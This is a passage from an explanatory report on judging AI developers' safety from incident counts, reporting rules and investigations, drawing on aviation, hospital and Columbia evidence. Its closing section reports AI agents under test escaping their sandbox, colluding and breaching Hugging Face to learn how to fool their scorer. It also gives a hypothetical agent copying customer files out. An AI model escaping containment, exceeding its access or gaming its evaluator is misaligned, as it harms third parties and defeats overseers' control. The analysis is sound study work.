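Nobody can obtain these reports through a public records request, CalMatters (2025) reported, but the state will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets. The office must also produce an annual report on the incidents, in anonymized form, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The first is due on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 the law had not required the state to release anything.

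New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues describe its triggers in the same terms as California's, and it does not require public disclosure either.

Mengesha and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports, but Wei and Heim also list China and South Korea in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026). The disagreement may be about what counts as an incident. China's rules require companies to report illegal content to the authorities, which could include a chatbot's political remarks as well as dangerous ones.

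### Six filters between an event and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six successive filters that an event must pass to reach a public database. The table follows two events through them. The first occurred in November 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and it reached the public databases. The second is a hypothetical near miss in which a coding agent working inside an AI company tries to copy confidential customer files to an outside server, but a network rule stops it.

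| Filter | Gemini's message to the student | The agent's failed file transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: does anyone notice? | The student reads the message on screen | Perhaps nobody, unless an engineer checks the network log |
| Attribution: does anyone recognise an AI failure? | Yes, since a chatbot wrote the message | An engineer may blame a badly written script |
| Recording: does a record survive? | The conversation is already in writing | The company may delete routine logs after a few weeks |
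| Disclosure: does the record reach someone who reports it? | The student is free to show it to a journalist | Staff may have signed confidentiality agreements, and the company has little reason to publish |
| Capture: does a database pick up the report? | Probably, since a famous product attracts plenty of coverage | Only if a contributor or news outlet notices the company's disclosure |
| Scope: does the event fit the database's definition? | Yes, as an alleged harm to a user | The AIID accepts near harms, and the OECD could list it as a hazard |

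Losses compound across the six filters. If each filter passed 80% of the events that reached it, only 26% would pass all six (0.8^6). If each passed half, fewer than 2% would reach the database. These rates are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones, but they show how a list can miss most incidents even when no single filter looks very strict.

The Gemini message was unusually likely to be recorded because it was dramatic, easy to understand, in English and about a famous product. Most chatbot failures happen in private. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in 2025 chatbots mishandled about 4 million American conversations about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and they applied that share to an estimate of all American chatbot users. They then multiplied the result by the share of poor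 answers, which they put at about 60% early in the year and 8% at the end.

The estimate is rough, because it assumes that other companies' users and models resemble OpenAI's and may count a long conversation more than once. But the AIID had six individual cases for the same year, so even if the true figure were a hundred times lower than the estimate, the database would have missed nearly all the cases. Other kinds of harm are even less visible. Mengesha and colleagues describe, for example, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only their own refused loan, so the pattern may never be noticed.

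The near miss would probably fail at one of the first four filters. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says that the incident databases do not track near misses, although the AIID's definition allows them. Changing the definition would do little good, because the editors rarely hear about near misses. Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers report near misses to governments, other developers and independent experts. SB 53 would probably not require a report of the failed file transfer, since the agent did no damage and the company's controls worked.

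The Federal Aviation Administration regulates American airlines, but NASA runs its voluntary system for reporting near misses. Wei and Heim explain that people trust the system because NASA has no power over airlines and can keep reporters anonymous. They also found that few reporting systems aim both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer a report. This is a good argument for keeping some AI incident reports confidential. However, a confidential system that works well for engineers could leave outside assessors with no more information than they have now.

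### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must publish the material risks they face, including those from AI. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and a company can be liable for a misleading statement. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether these filings cover the harms listed in the incident databases.

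The researchers merged the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into a list of 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents, and the AI risks mentioned in the filings, into the same 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, a company that had provided or deployed the AI system had filings from before and after the incident. The researchers checked whether the company had disclosed the incident's type of risk beforehand, and whether it did so in its next filing or reported the incident directly.

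| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

In their filings, companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In one case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, mentioned no risk of that type in its filings before or after. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the pattern to the purpose of the filings. A crash or security flaw can cost the company money, but damage to a country's press usually doesn't.

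Even when a company had disclosed the type of risk, it had usually given only a general warning. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but this may be because companies added standard warnings about AI, not because they became more open. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research on cybersecurity, which found that SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose the risk whether or not they were especially exposed to it, and that their warnings were then less closely linked to later breaches.

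The study excludes companies that are not registered with the SEC, so it leaves out some of the most important AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The study's headline figure, that 50% of incidents had no matching disclosure, also depends on how closely a warning has to match an incident. The share falls to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts. A stricter comparison of the actual wording would raise it. Using language models to do the sorting is probably a smaller problem, since a human coder's classifications closely matched the main model's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from the filings.

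A missing disclosure does not prove that a company hid something. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, possibly because one incident hardly matters to investors in such a large company. The researchers also started from the databases and looked for matches in the filings, so their figures leave out any incidents that companies disclosed but the databases missed.

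### Estimating what is missing

Two overlapping lists can give an estimate of how many incidents are on neither. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose one list has 30 incidents, another has 20, and 6 appear in both. The longer list includes 6 of the 20 incidents on the shorter one, or 30%. If it also includes 30% of all incidents, its 30 entries are 30% of the total, and the total is 100:

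30 × 20 / 6 = 100

Together the lists contain 30 + 20 − 6 = 44 different incidents, so an estimated 56 are missing from both.

This works only if being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Two lists that both rely on the press break that condition. Suppose there are 100 incidents, but journalists report only 40 of them. One list includes 30 of those 40, and the other includes 20. Even if the two selections are independent, the lists will have about 30 × 20 / 40 = 15 incidents in common. The formula then gives 30 × 20 / 15 = 40, which is the correct number of incidents in the press but leaves out the 60 that journalists didn't report.

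In practice the estimate could be even lower, because overlap increases when a major story reaches both lists, as is likely, and when the lists' maintainers take incidents from each other. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the 657 incidents in the AIID by May 2024. Poor matching raises the estimate. If an analyst missed three of the six matches in the first example because the headlines differed, the estimate would double to 200.

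A better estimate would need a list of incidents that does not depend on journalists, such as the confidential reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. Those reports would cover only the severe events that the law defines, and outsiders would struggle to match anonymized versions to entries in a public database. State officials could match them because they have the original reports.

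## Does a higher incident count mean a less safe developer?

A developer with more known incidents than its competitors is not necessarily less safe. Its systems may fail more often, but it may also have more users, look harder for failures or admit to more of them. A simple formula keeps these explanations apart:

expected known incidents = true rate × exposure × chance of detection × chance of disclosure × chance of capture

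The true rate is the number of incidents per unit of activity. Exposure is the amount of activity in which incidents could occur, measured in units such as users, test runs or agent-hours (hours AI agents spend working). The three chances group the previous section's six filters into three steps: noticing an AI failure, telling outsiders about it and recording it in a database or assessment.

Suppose two developers each run 10 million agent-hours in a year.

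| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million agent-hours | 4 | 10 |
| Incidents in the year | 40 | 100 |
| Chance of detection | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance of disclosure, once detected | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance of capture, once disclosed | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected known incidents | 14.4 | 5.4 |

A has nearly three times as many known incidents as B, even though B has two and a half times as many incidents in total. An incident at A has a 36% chance of becoming known, compared with 5.4% at B, so B would need about 267 incidents a year to have as many known incidents as A. If B improved its monitoring and raised its chance of detecting an incident from 30% to 60%, its known incidents would double to 10.8 a year, and a reader who saw only the counts would think that B had become more dangerous.

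These chances are invented, because outsiders can't observe the real ones at AI companies, but American hospitals give some idea of how low they can be. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals' own systems had captured harm that its reviewers had already found in patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. The systems had missed 49% of the 299 harm events found among 770 patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the misses to narrow definitions of harm, under which staff often did not count the event. Engineers at an AI company could similarly miss an incident by treating an agent's attempt to get around a permission as an ordinary bug. The hospitals also disclosed few of the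 events they had captured, as the title of HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* indicates (CMS runs Medicare).

### Incidents per what?

An assessor can correct for differences in exposure by dividing incidents by usage, but the result depends on how usage is measured. In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang object to counting airline accidents per flying hour, because most accidents happen during take-off, approach or landing. An airline with longer flights would look safer per hour even if each of its flights was just as dangerous as other airlines' flights, so they prefer to measure risk per flight.

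The same thing can happen with AI agents. Suppose the only dangerous moment in a task comes at the end, when the agent changes a live system. If one developer's agents work for ten hours on each task and another's work for one hour, the first developer will have a tenth as many incidents per agent-hour, although the risk per task is equal. Some hours are also more dangerous than others. *The relationship between safety climate and injury rates across industries* (2006) criticises earlier research for rarely controlling for differences in hazard between industries. An AI developer whose chatbot mostly answers questions about cooking will probably have fewer serious incidents per user than one whose agents can delete databases, even if the chatbot's developer is less careful.

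*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) made the most detailed attempt to divide AI incidents by usage, as road deaths are divided by vehicle-miles. Public data could not support an absolute rate, so the paper examined whether incidents were growing more slowly than usage.

For incidents, they averaged four series: entries in the AI Incident Database about generative AI, lawsuits, and two series built from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own disclosures, such as the number of accounts Anthropic banned. For usage, they averaged users of ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens (the small units of text that models process) and business spending on access to models, which they counted twice. They scaled each series to equal 1 in 2023 where they had a value for that year. By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26, so incidents per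 unit of usage had fallen to about 20% of the 2023 level.

The researchers repeated the calculation leaving out each series in turn, and then each pair of series. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions, so it's unlikely that one odd series produced the result, but this check can't rule out a bias that several series share. In the formula, known incidents per unit of usage also fall if incidents become less likely to reach the public. That likelihood would have had to drop to a fifth of its former level in two years to explain the whole decline.

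A drop that large is possible for incidents in the press, because journalists and volunteer editors can handle only so many stories, and a chatbot's bad advice is less newsworthy than it was in 2023. Trout and colleagues themselves suspect that under-reporting is the dominant bias in the AI Incident Database. The company disclosures are biased in the other direction, because a company that spends more on detection finds more misuse, and its totals include harm it prevented. The number of lawsuits depends on which cases lawyers think they can win. Reasoning models inflate usage figures measured in tokens, because they write out long chains of text before they answer.

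The choice of series makes a large difference to the apparent improvement.

| Incidents | Usage | Period | Growth in incidents | Growth in usage | Final ratio (start = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Business spending on model access | 2023–2025 | about 2× | 25× | 8.7% |
| Lawsuits | Business spending on model access | 2023–2025 | about 3× | 25× | 12.1% |
| OpenAI's content moderation | Daily ChatGPT messages | 2024–2025 | 5.1× | 5.8× | 87.5% |

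The first row implies that the rate fell by about 70% a year, and the last that it fell by 12.5%. Only the last row takes both figures from the same developer. Trout also works for a company that insures AI agents and benefits if customers believe the risk is manageable. But the paper does not simply play down the risk, since it warns that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. The ratio cannot show this because it counts a wrongly promised refund and a death equally.

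These figures can't be used to rank developers, because that would require the same measure of usage for each company. Trout and colleagues used weekly users for ChatGPT but monthly users for Gemini. A product has fewer users in a week than in a month, so dividing incident counts by these numbers would make OpenAI look worse than it is.

### How much can a few incidents show?

Small counts differ by chance even when detection is perfect and exposure is equal. Suppose that developer A has two incidents in a year and developer B has six. If they were equally safe, each of the eight incidents would be as likely to happen at one as at the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as two to six is

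2 × (1 + 8 + 28) / 256 = 0.29

If developer A has two incidents and developer B has six, the difference could easily be due to chance. There are 256 ways to divide eight incidents between two developers. A has none in 1 of them, one in 8 and two in 28, which makes 37 splits at least this uneven. B has two or fewer in another 37. If each incident were equally likely to occur at either developer, the probability of a split at least this uneven would therefore be 74/256, or about 0.29. This is a two-sided p-value. Researchers conventionally want a value below 0.05 before they reject chance as an explanation, and B would need ten incidents against A's two to reach it. Twenty incidents against 60 would pass easily, although the proportion is the same as in two against six.

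A high p-value isn't evidence that two developers are equally safe. If A's true rate is two incidents a year and B's is six, there is still about a one in ten chance that B will finish the year with no more incidents than A.

A year without incidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a developer averages λ incidents a year, the chance of a year with none is e^−λ, which is about 5% when λ is 3. A clean year is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 3 incidents a year, at one-sided 95% confidence. This limit covers only incidents the assessor would have heard about. If only 5.4% of incidents become known, as at developer B in the first example, a clean public record is compatible with up to about 56 incidents a year.

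Grades can exaggerate such small differences. In 1997 the Air Travelers Association, an American group, gave airlines letter grades based on fatal accidents per departure. Barnett and Wang describe two airlines with 200,000 departures each. The one with no fatal accidents would get an A, and the one with a single accident that killed one passenger would get an F.

They also tested whether the seven largest long-established American airlines really differed in safety. Between 1987 and 1996, the risk of death per flight on USAir was about five times the combined risk on the others. But the seven airlines had only 15 accidents in which passengers died. If those accidents had been distributed at random, in proportion to each airline's flights, there would have been an 11% chance of the unluckiest airline having as large a share of the losses as USAir. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had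 been about a fifth of the others', which also suggests that luck explains much of the difference.

Construction companies have far more injuries to count than airlines have crashes, but they still run into this problem. Their standard measure, the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), is the number of injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid, or keep someone from their normal work, per 200,000 hours worked (about a year's work for 100 full-time employees). *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) compares a hypothetical company that has 7 recordable injuries in 980,000 hours with one that has 24 in 6 million hours. The difference between their rates, 1.4 and 0.8, is not statistically significant (the p-value is about 0.2), even though the first is nearly twice the second. The 95% confidence intervals, which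 show the range of true rates that would fit the data, are 0.69 to 2.95 for the first company and 0.54 to 1.19 for the second, so they overlap.

The researchers also analysed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They reported that 96–98% of the variation in injury rates was random, and that a company needed at least 100 months of data before its past rate was reasonably useful for predicting its future one. These figures warrant caution because the reported total of 3.26 trillion working hours must be a mistake. It would mean that the ten companies together employed more than 100 million full-time workers throughout the period. A reader can't tell whether the mistake affected the results. The confidence intervals are still sound because they don't depend on this dataset.

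If an AI developer needed anything like 100 months of data, its record would be obsolete before it was long enough, because developers replace their models much more often than that. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers can't rely on past losses for the same reason.

### When one fault causes many incidents

All these tests assume that incidents are independent, meaning that one incident doesn't make another more likely. Hallowell and colleagues consider this reasonable for injuries on construction sites. It is much less reasonable for AI, because thousands of customers may use the same model, and a single fault in it can affect them all. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for over 80% of business deployments.

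Suppose five of developer B's six incidents come from one faulty update, which made its agent delete files at five customers. B's incidents then have two separate causes, the same number as A's if A's two incidents are unrelated. The count of six measures how many customers suffered, which matters, but it gives little evidence about how often B makes mistakes. An assessor examining B's practices should count causes and also ask why nobody stopped the update after the first customer complained.

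The rule for clean years also fails when incidents share a cause. A developer that releases a serious fault once every ten years on average, with each fault causing 50 incidents, will average five incidents a year, but about 90% of its years will be clean. After a clean year, the rule would put the upper limit at three incidents a year, which is below the true average. A developer worried about rare, widespread failures should expect a quiet year whether or not its precautions are good.

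Incident databases often lack the information needed to group incidents by cause. Two news stories about deleted files may describe the same fault or two different ones, and usually only the developer can tell.

### Do minor incidents predict disasters?

If minor incidents and disasters had the same causes, assessors could use the frequent minor ones to predict the rare severe ones, and having few disasters to count would largely stop being a problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration followed this reasoning in 1996 when it compared airlines on all their accidents and incidents. The idea is attractive because chance often plays a part in whether an error kills anyone.

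Barnett and Wang tested whether non-fatal events are a useful warning of fatal ones, using data on major American airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. They compared each airline's rate of non-fatal events with a passenger's chance of being killed on a randomly chosen flight. If non-fatal events were a useful warning, the correlation would be well above zero.

| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
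|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Airlines with more non-fatal events had a slightly lower risk of death, and the correlation was more negative for more serious events. Chance explains this pattern better than fuller reporting by careful airlines, which would affect the counts of serious accidents least because those are the hardest events to leave out. With ten airlines, for example, a correlation would have to be stronger than about ±0.63 to be statistically significant. The table therefore gives no good reason to think that minor events make an airline safer, or to use them as a warning.

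Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, major American airlines' reported accidents and incidents per 100,000 flights doubled, while passengers' risk of death on those airlines fell by two-thirds. An observer who relied on the reported rate would have wrongly concluded that flying was becoming more dangerous.

Hallowell and colleagues likewise found no association between construction companies' injury rates and deaths. They suggest that deaths follow different patterns from injuries and happen for different reasons. This could be the case if, for example, most recorded injuries were cuts and sprains while most deaths came from falls or electrocution. But the study covered only ten companies, which may have had too few deaths for the researchers to detect a weak link.

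This finding is compatible with the link that Beus and colleagues found between safety climate and injuries, which hardly depended on how researchers measured injuries. An average over many studies can reveal a weak relationship even if any single company's injury rate is mostly noise. The two teams also studied different relationships. Beus and colleagues looked at whether attitudes are linked to injuries, while Hallowell and colleagues looked at whether injuries are linked to deaths. An AI developer with many minor incidents may well have a worse safety climate than its competitors, but that would not show that it is more likely to cause a disaster.

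Whether this evidence applies to AI depends on the kind of incident. A chatbot that invents a refund policy has probably not failed for the same reason as one that helps someone make a weapon, so counting the first kind of failure will not predict the second. But an agent that ignores instructions not to touch a test file may later ignore instructions not to touch a customer's database. Every copy of a model has the same training, while a building company's workers differ from one another, so a minor failure may reveal more about a model than a minor injury does about a building company. An assessor who treats minor incidents as a warning of disaster should explain what cause the two would share.

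### When more reports are a good sign

Evidence from hospitals in England, which report incidents to a national system, suggests that a high count can even be mildly encouraging. Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, examined 18 months of reports from all of England's acute hospitals. Hospitals that reported more incidents scored better on safety culture in staff surveys and had better risk management ratings. Reporting rates had no apparent link to death rates adjusted for the kinds of patients treated.

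Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, repeated the comparison when reporting was much more common. They used 399,751 reports from 2011, covering 148 hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. The median trust made 5.87 reports per 100 admissions.

| Measure for each trust | Correlation with its reporting rate |
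|---|---|
| Adjusted death rate | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Staff say they have seen an incident in the last month | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Staff say they have reported an incident in the last month | 0.18 |
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 |
| Staff say the trust tells them about incidents | 0.23 |
| Staff say the trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 |

The second and fourth rows show that reporting rates had no clear relationship with how many staff had seen an incident, but were higher where staff felt encouraged to report. We would expect this if the differences in reporting rates between trusts came more from reporting habits than from danger. Howell and colleagues concluded that nobody should use reporting rates to assess hospital safety.

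The growth of the reporting system supports the same conclusion. Acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, and by 2013 they were filing more than a million a year. That increase doesn't imply that English hospitals had become many times more dangerous.

The correlations are weak, however. Even the strongest, 0.26, accounts for only about 7% of the variation between trusts, so an assessor can't conclude from one trust's high count that it has a good culture. Adjusted death rates are also an imperfect measure of safety. Most patients who die in hospital die of their illnesses, so a hospital could make many avoidable mistakes without a visible effect on its death rate.

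Research in other workplaces suggests why less safe organisations may record fewer incidents. Probst (2015), in *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement*, surveyed 1,238 employees in 33 organisations about reported and unreported accidents. Under-reporting was more common where supervisors did less to enforce safety and, less consistently, where the organisation's safety climate was poor. If that is generally true, the least safe employers leave the largest share of their accidents unrecorded, and comparing recorded accidents makes them look safer than they are.

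This evidence transfers best to incidents that AI developers report themselves. Alibaba's disclosure of its cryptocurrency-mining agent, for instance, is some evidence of openness. Outsiders found the sexualised images that Grok produced, so xAI's reporting habits had little to do with that discovery. An assessor should therefore separate incidents that a developer disclosed from those that others discovered. A long list of disclosed incidents may reflect good monitoring, but a long list of incidents found by outsiders is hard to interpret charitably, at least after adjusting for the number of users.

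### What counts can still tell a reader

Developers' incident counts should be easier to compare when they cover only severe public harm, because such harm is hard to hide and its chances of detection, disclosure and capture are all fairly high. An airliner can't crash in secret, which is one reason Barnett and Wang based their measure on deaths. But severe incidents are rare, so the problem of small numbers returns. The cause of a public harm may also remain hidden. If a bank's payment system fails for a day, everyone will know about the failure, but perhaps only the bank and its supplier will know that an AI agent caused it.

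A second argument is that one developer's trend can be informative when a comparison between developers isn't. If the chances that a developer's incidents are detected, disclosed and captured stay the same, they cancel out when a reader compares one year with another. Suppose its known incidents rise from 20 to 80 while its usage doubles. Its incident rate per unit of usage has doubled, whether the public hears about half of its incidents or a twentieth. Chance would rarely produce so large a change if the incidents were independent.

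This works only if detection is stable. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the inspector general found in 2012 that American hospitals missed 86% of harm events, compared with 49% in the later study. The proportion of Medicare patients harmed stayed at roughly a quarter. If the studies are comparable, the share of harm events that hospitals recorded rose from 14% to 51%, and the number recorded per patient more than tripled, while the number of patients harmed hardly changed. A developer that releases new monitoring tools every few months could see a similar rise, so a reader should check whether it changed its monitoring or its definition of an incident before treating its trend as a change in safety.

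Mandatory reporting should help, because it gives every developer the same definition and makes it riskier not to report. Evidence from American nursing homes suggests that it reduces underreporting without eliminating it. When a fall causes major injury, the home must record it in the resident's assessment. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed to Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* covers 42,236 falls so serious that the resident went to hospital (HHS OIG, 2026). For-profit homes failed to report 45% of them, non-profit homes 39% and government homes 33%. The unreported share ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC.

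In the formula, the chance of disclosure would be 0.79 for South Dakota and 0.36 for Washington. If residents fell equally often in both places, South Dakota would report more than twice as many falls. That distortion is serious, but it is smaller than the one in the invented example at the start of this section, where A's incidents were almost seven times as likely as B's to become known. If legal duties could bring AI developers' disclosure rates within a factor of two of one another, incident counts would be much more useful than they are now. Checking the reports against another source, as the inspector general did, would also help. Insurance claims might eventually provide such a source for AI, and Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database that includes private data from policyholders.

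### What happens when low counts earn rewards

Incident counts become less reliable when people have a reason to keep them low. SHP's *Safety Metrics*, from the health-and-safety trade press, describes how bonuses tied to injury rates can lead employers to under-report or reclassify injuries. For example, a cut that needs stitches is recordable but one that needs only first aid is not, so a manager whose bonus depends on the injury rate may give only first aid to a worker who needs stitches.

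Nursing homes have a similar incentive, because the government publishes their fall rates on Care Compare, a website that helps families choose a home. The homes with the lowest published rates were the least likely to have reported the falls that HHS OIG examined. This is partly automatic, since leaving out falls lowers a home's rate whatever its motive. But a family that chose a home for its low rate could easily have picked one that was worse at reporting falls and no better at preventing them. HHS OIG found the same pattern among agencies that care for patients at home, which left out 55% of serious falls.

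AI developers have even more room to reclassify events, since a company can call an agent's escape from its test environment a surprising test result instead of a breach of a safety limit. Suppose developer B starts to cut managers' bonuses for every reported incident, and its chance of disclosure falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The expected number of known incidents would then fall from 5.4 to 2.7. The company could announce that it had halved its incidents, though its agents would still be causing 100 a year.

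Scorecards can create the same incentive from outside if reviewers deduct marks for every listed incident. A developer can then improve its grade by monitoring less, and its competitors will notice that companies that publish their failures get the worst grades. Reviewers could instead judge each reported incident by its severity and the company's response, and save the heaviest penalties for incidents that the company knew about and concealed. Developers might respond by publishing hundreds of trivial reports to appear open. About 70% of reports from English hospitals already concern events that harmed nobody, so an assessor who gives credit for openness would need to read the reports instead of counting them.

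## What can the investigation of one incident show about a developer?

An incident count treats every event the same, but investigating one event can show who noticed the problem first, who could have stopped it and why they didn't. Those details bear directly on safety culture. But investigators find them only if they look for them, and the two published investigations of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face focused mostly on other questions.

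### From a broken part to an organisation

On 1 February 2003 the American space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. The physical cause was a piece of insulating foam that came off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and broke through the edge of the left wing, leaving a hole that let in superheated air during the return. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives NASA's history and culture as much weight as the physical cause, although a narrower investigation could have stopped at telling NASA to fix the foam.

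The board argued that many investigations identify the part that broke and then the person closest to it, such as an engineer who got a calculation wrong. The organisation then repairs the part, retrains or replaces the person, and believes it has solved the problem. To avoid this, investigators have to keep asking questions after they find the broken part.

| Step | Question | Answer for Columbia |
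|---|---|---|
| Timeline | What happened, and in what order? | Foam hit the wing at launch, and the shuttle broke up 16 days later |
| Barriers | Which safeguards should have stopped it? | Safety staff often accepted critical risks without analysis to support the decision |
| Earlier warnings | Had something similar happened before? | Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights, and NASA had learned to tolerate it |
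| Decisions | Who could have acted? | Staff made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, and NASA missed at least eight other chances to discover the damage |
| Incentives | Why did inaction seem reasonable? | Budgets were tight, schedules were demanding and earlier flights had ended well |

The figures for requests and missed chances come from a passage by the board that Spaceflight Now reproduced. Answering the last two questions took a lot of work. The board had 13 members, more than 120 staff and help from about 400 NASA engineers. Over nearly seven months, they examined more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews. Many people connected with the shuttle also spoke to them off the record.

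Without this access, an assessor who heard NASA's first briefings would probably have given the agency a good grade. The briefings described a cautious agency in which any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that they "did not reflect reality". In 1996 an outside safety panel reviewed NASA's plan to hand much of the shuttle work to a single contractor and found that the plan had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later another team found that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify taking greater risks.

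### Hindsight and the choice of a root cause

Investigators are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. Before the Columbia accident, foam had hit space shuttles without destroying one. Managers took this as evidence that foam strikes were harmless, but anyone who reads the same records after the accident will see a series of warnings.

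The best protection against hindsight is evidence from before the event. The board cited a 1990 review by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The review found that the safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. In 2002 a task force warned that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a mission. Both findings came before the accident, so it couldn't have influenced them. Investigators can still pick out the critical reviews and ignore the reassuring ones, but the board, to its credit, also reported the favourable review of 1996.

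Besides hindsight, another difficulty is that investigators partly choose what to call the "root cause". Without the foam strike, Columbia would have survived. It might also have survived if managers had obtained pictures of the wing, if the safety offices had been independent, or if NASA had not accepted certain compromises to get the shuttle approved. The board listed all of these, along with the lack of an agreed national vision for human space flight. An investigator could go back further, but usually stops at a cause that somebody has the power to fix.

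The choice affects what happens next. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* separates recommendations that NASA should carry out before the next flight from those for the longer term. The recommendations for before the next flight mostly concerned the physical cause, while most of the organisational ones were for the longer term. So even this board, which considered NASA's culture as important a cause as the foam strike, did not generally make cultural changes a condition for flying again.

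### Two investigations of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated test environment, worked together without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August. The same day, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

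*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), published on the website of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, summarises the report that Greenblatt produced with two METR employees. The summary is not a third investigation, so the same conclusion on both organisations' websites is one piece of evidence.

| | Columbia board | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
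|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Why did the accident happen, including NASA's part in it? | What happened technically, why did safeguards fail and what will change? | How did the agents behave, reason and collaborate? |
| Time | Nearly seven months | About five weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the breach | Six days at OpenAI, over three visits |
| Access | Documents, staff, wreckage and public testimony | Its own systems and staff, with outside advisers | About 1,300 agent transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers |
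| Control over publication | The board | OpenAI | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Management decisions | Examined in depth | Mentions some but doesn't explain them | Outside the agreed scope |

METR's team had some unusually good evidence. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), and OpenAI attested that it had not redacted them. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

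The two reports disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to steal solutions to their tasks, and Fortune (2026) gave a similar explanation in July when it covered Hugging Face's account of the breach. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They expected it to check whether they had obtained their answers legitimately. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not switched on such a check.

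This difference matters for prevention. Protecting the answers better could help against agents that break in to steal them, but it would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers and wanted to fool the scorer. Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its systems, but the transcripts were needed to show why. METR reached its conclusion without seeing OpenAI's report, so the disagreement suggests that the outside team did not simply repeat what its host believed.

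METR's findings have weaknesses, most of which METR points out. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR found that they made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and it could not rule out that they had deliberately misled the investigators.

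Six days was also very little time. OpenAI first gave the team about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It supplied a much broader set for the third visit, after the investigators pointed out gaps. Until then, they had mistaken "PHASEONE", an agent's name that kept appearing in the agents' messages, for a stage in a project. If OpenAI had held the investigators to the original two days, their report might well have contained more errors of this kind.

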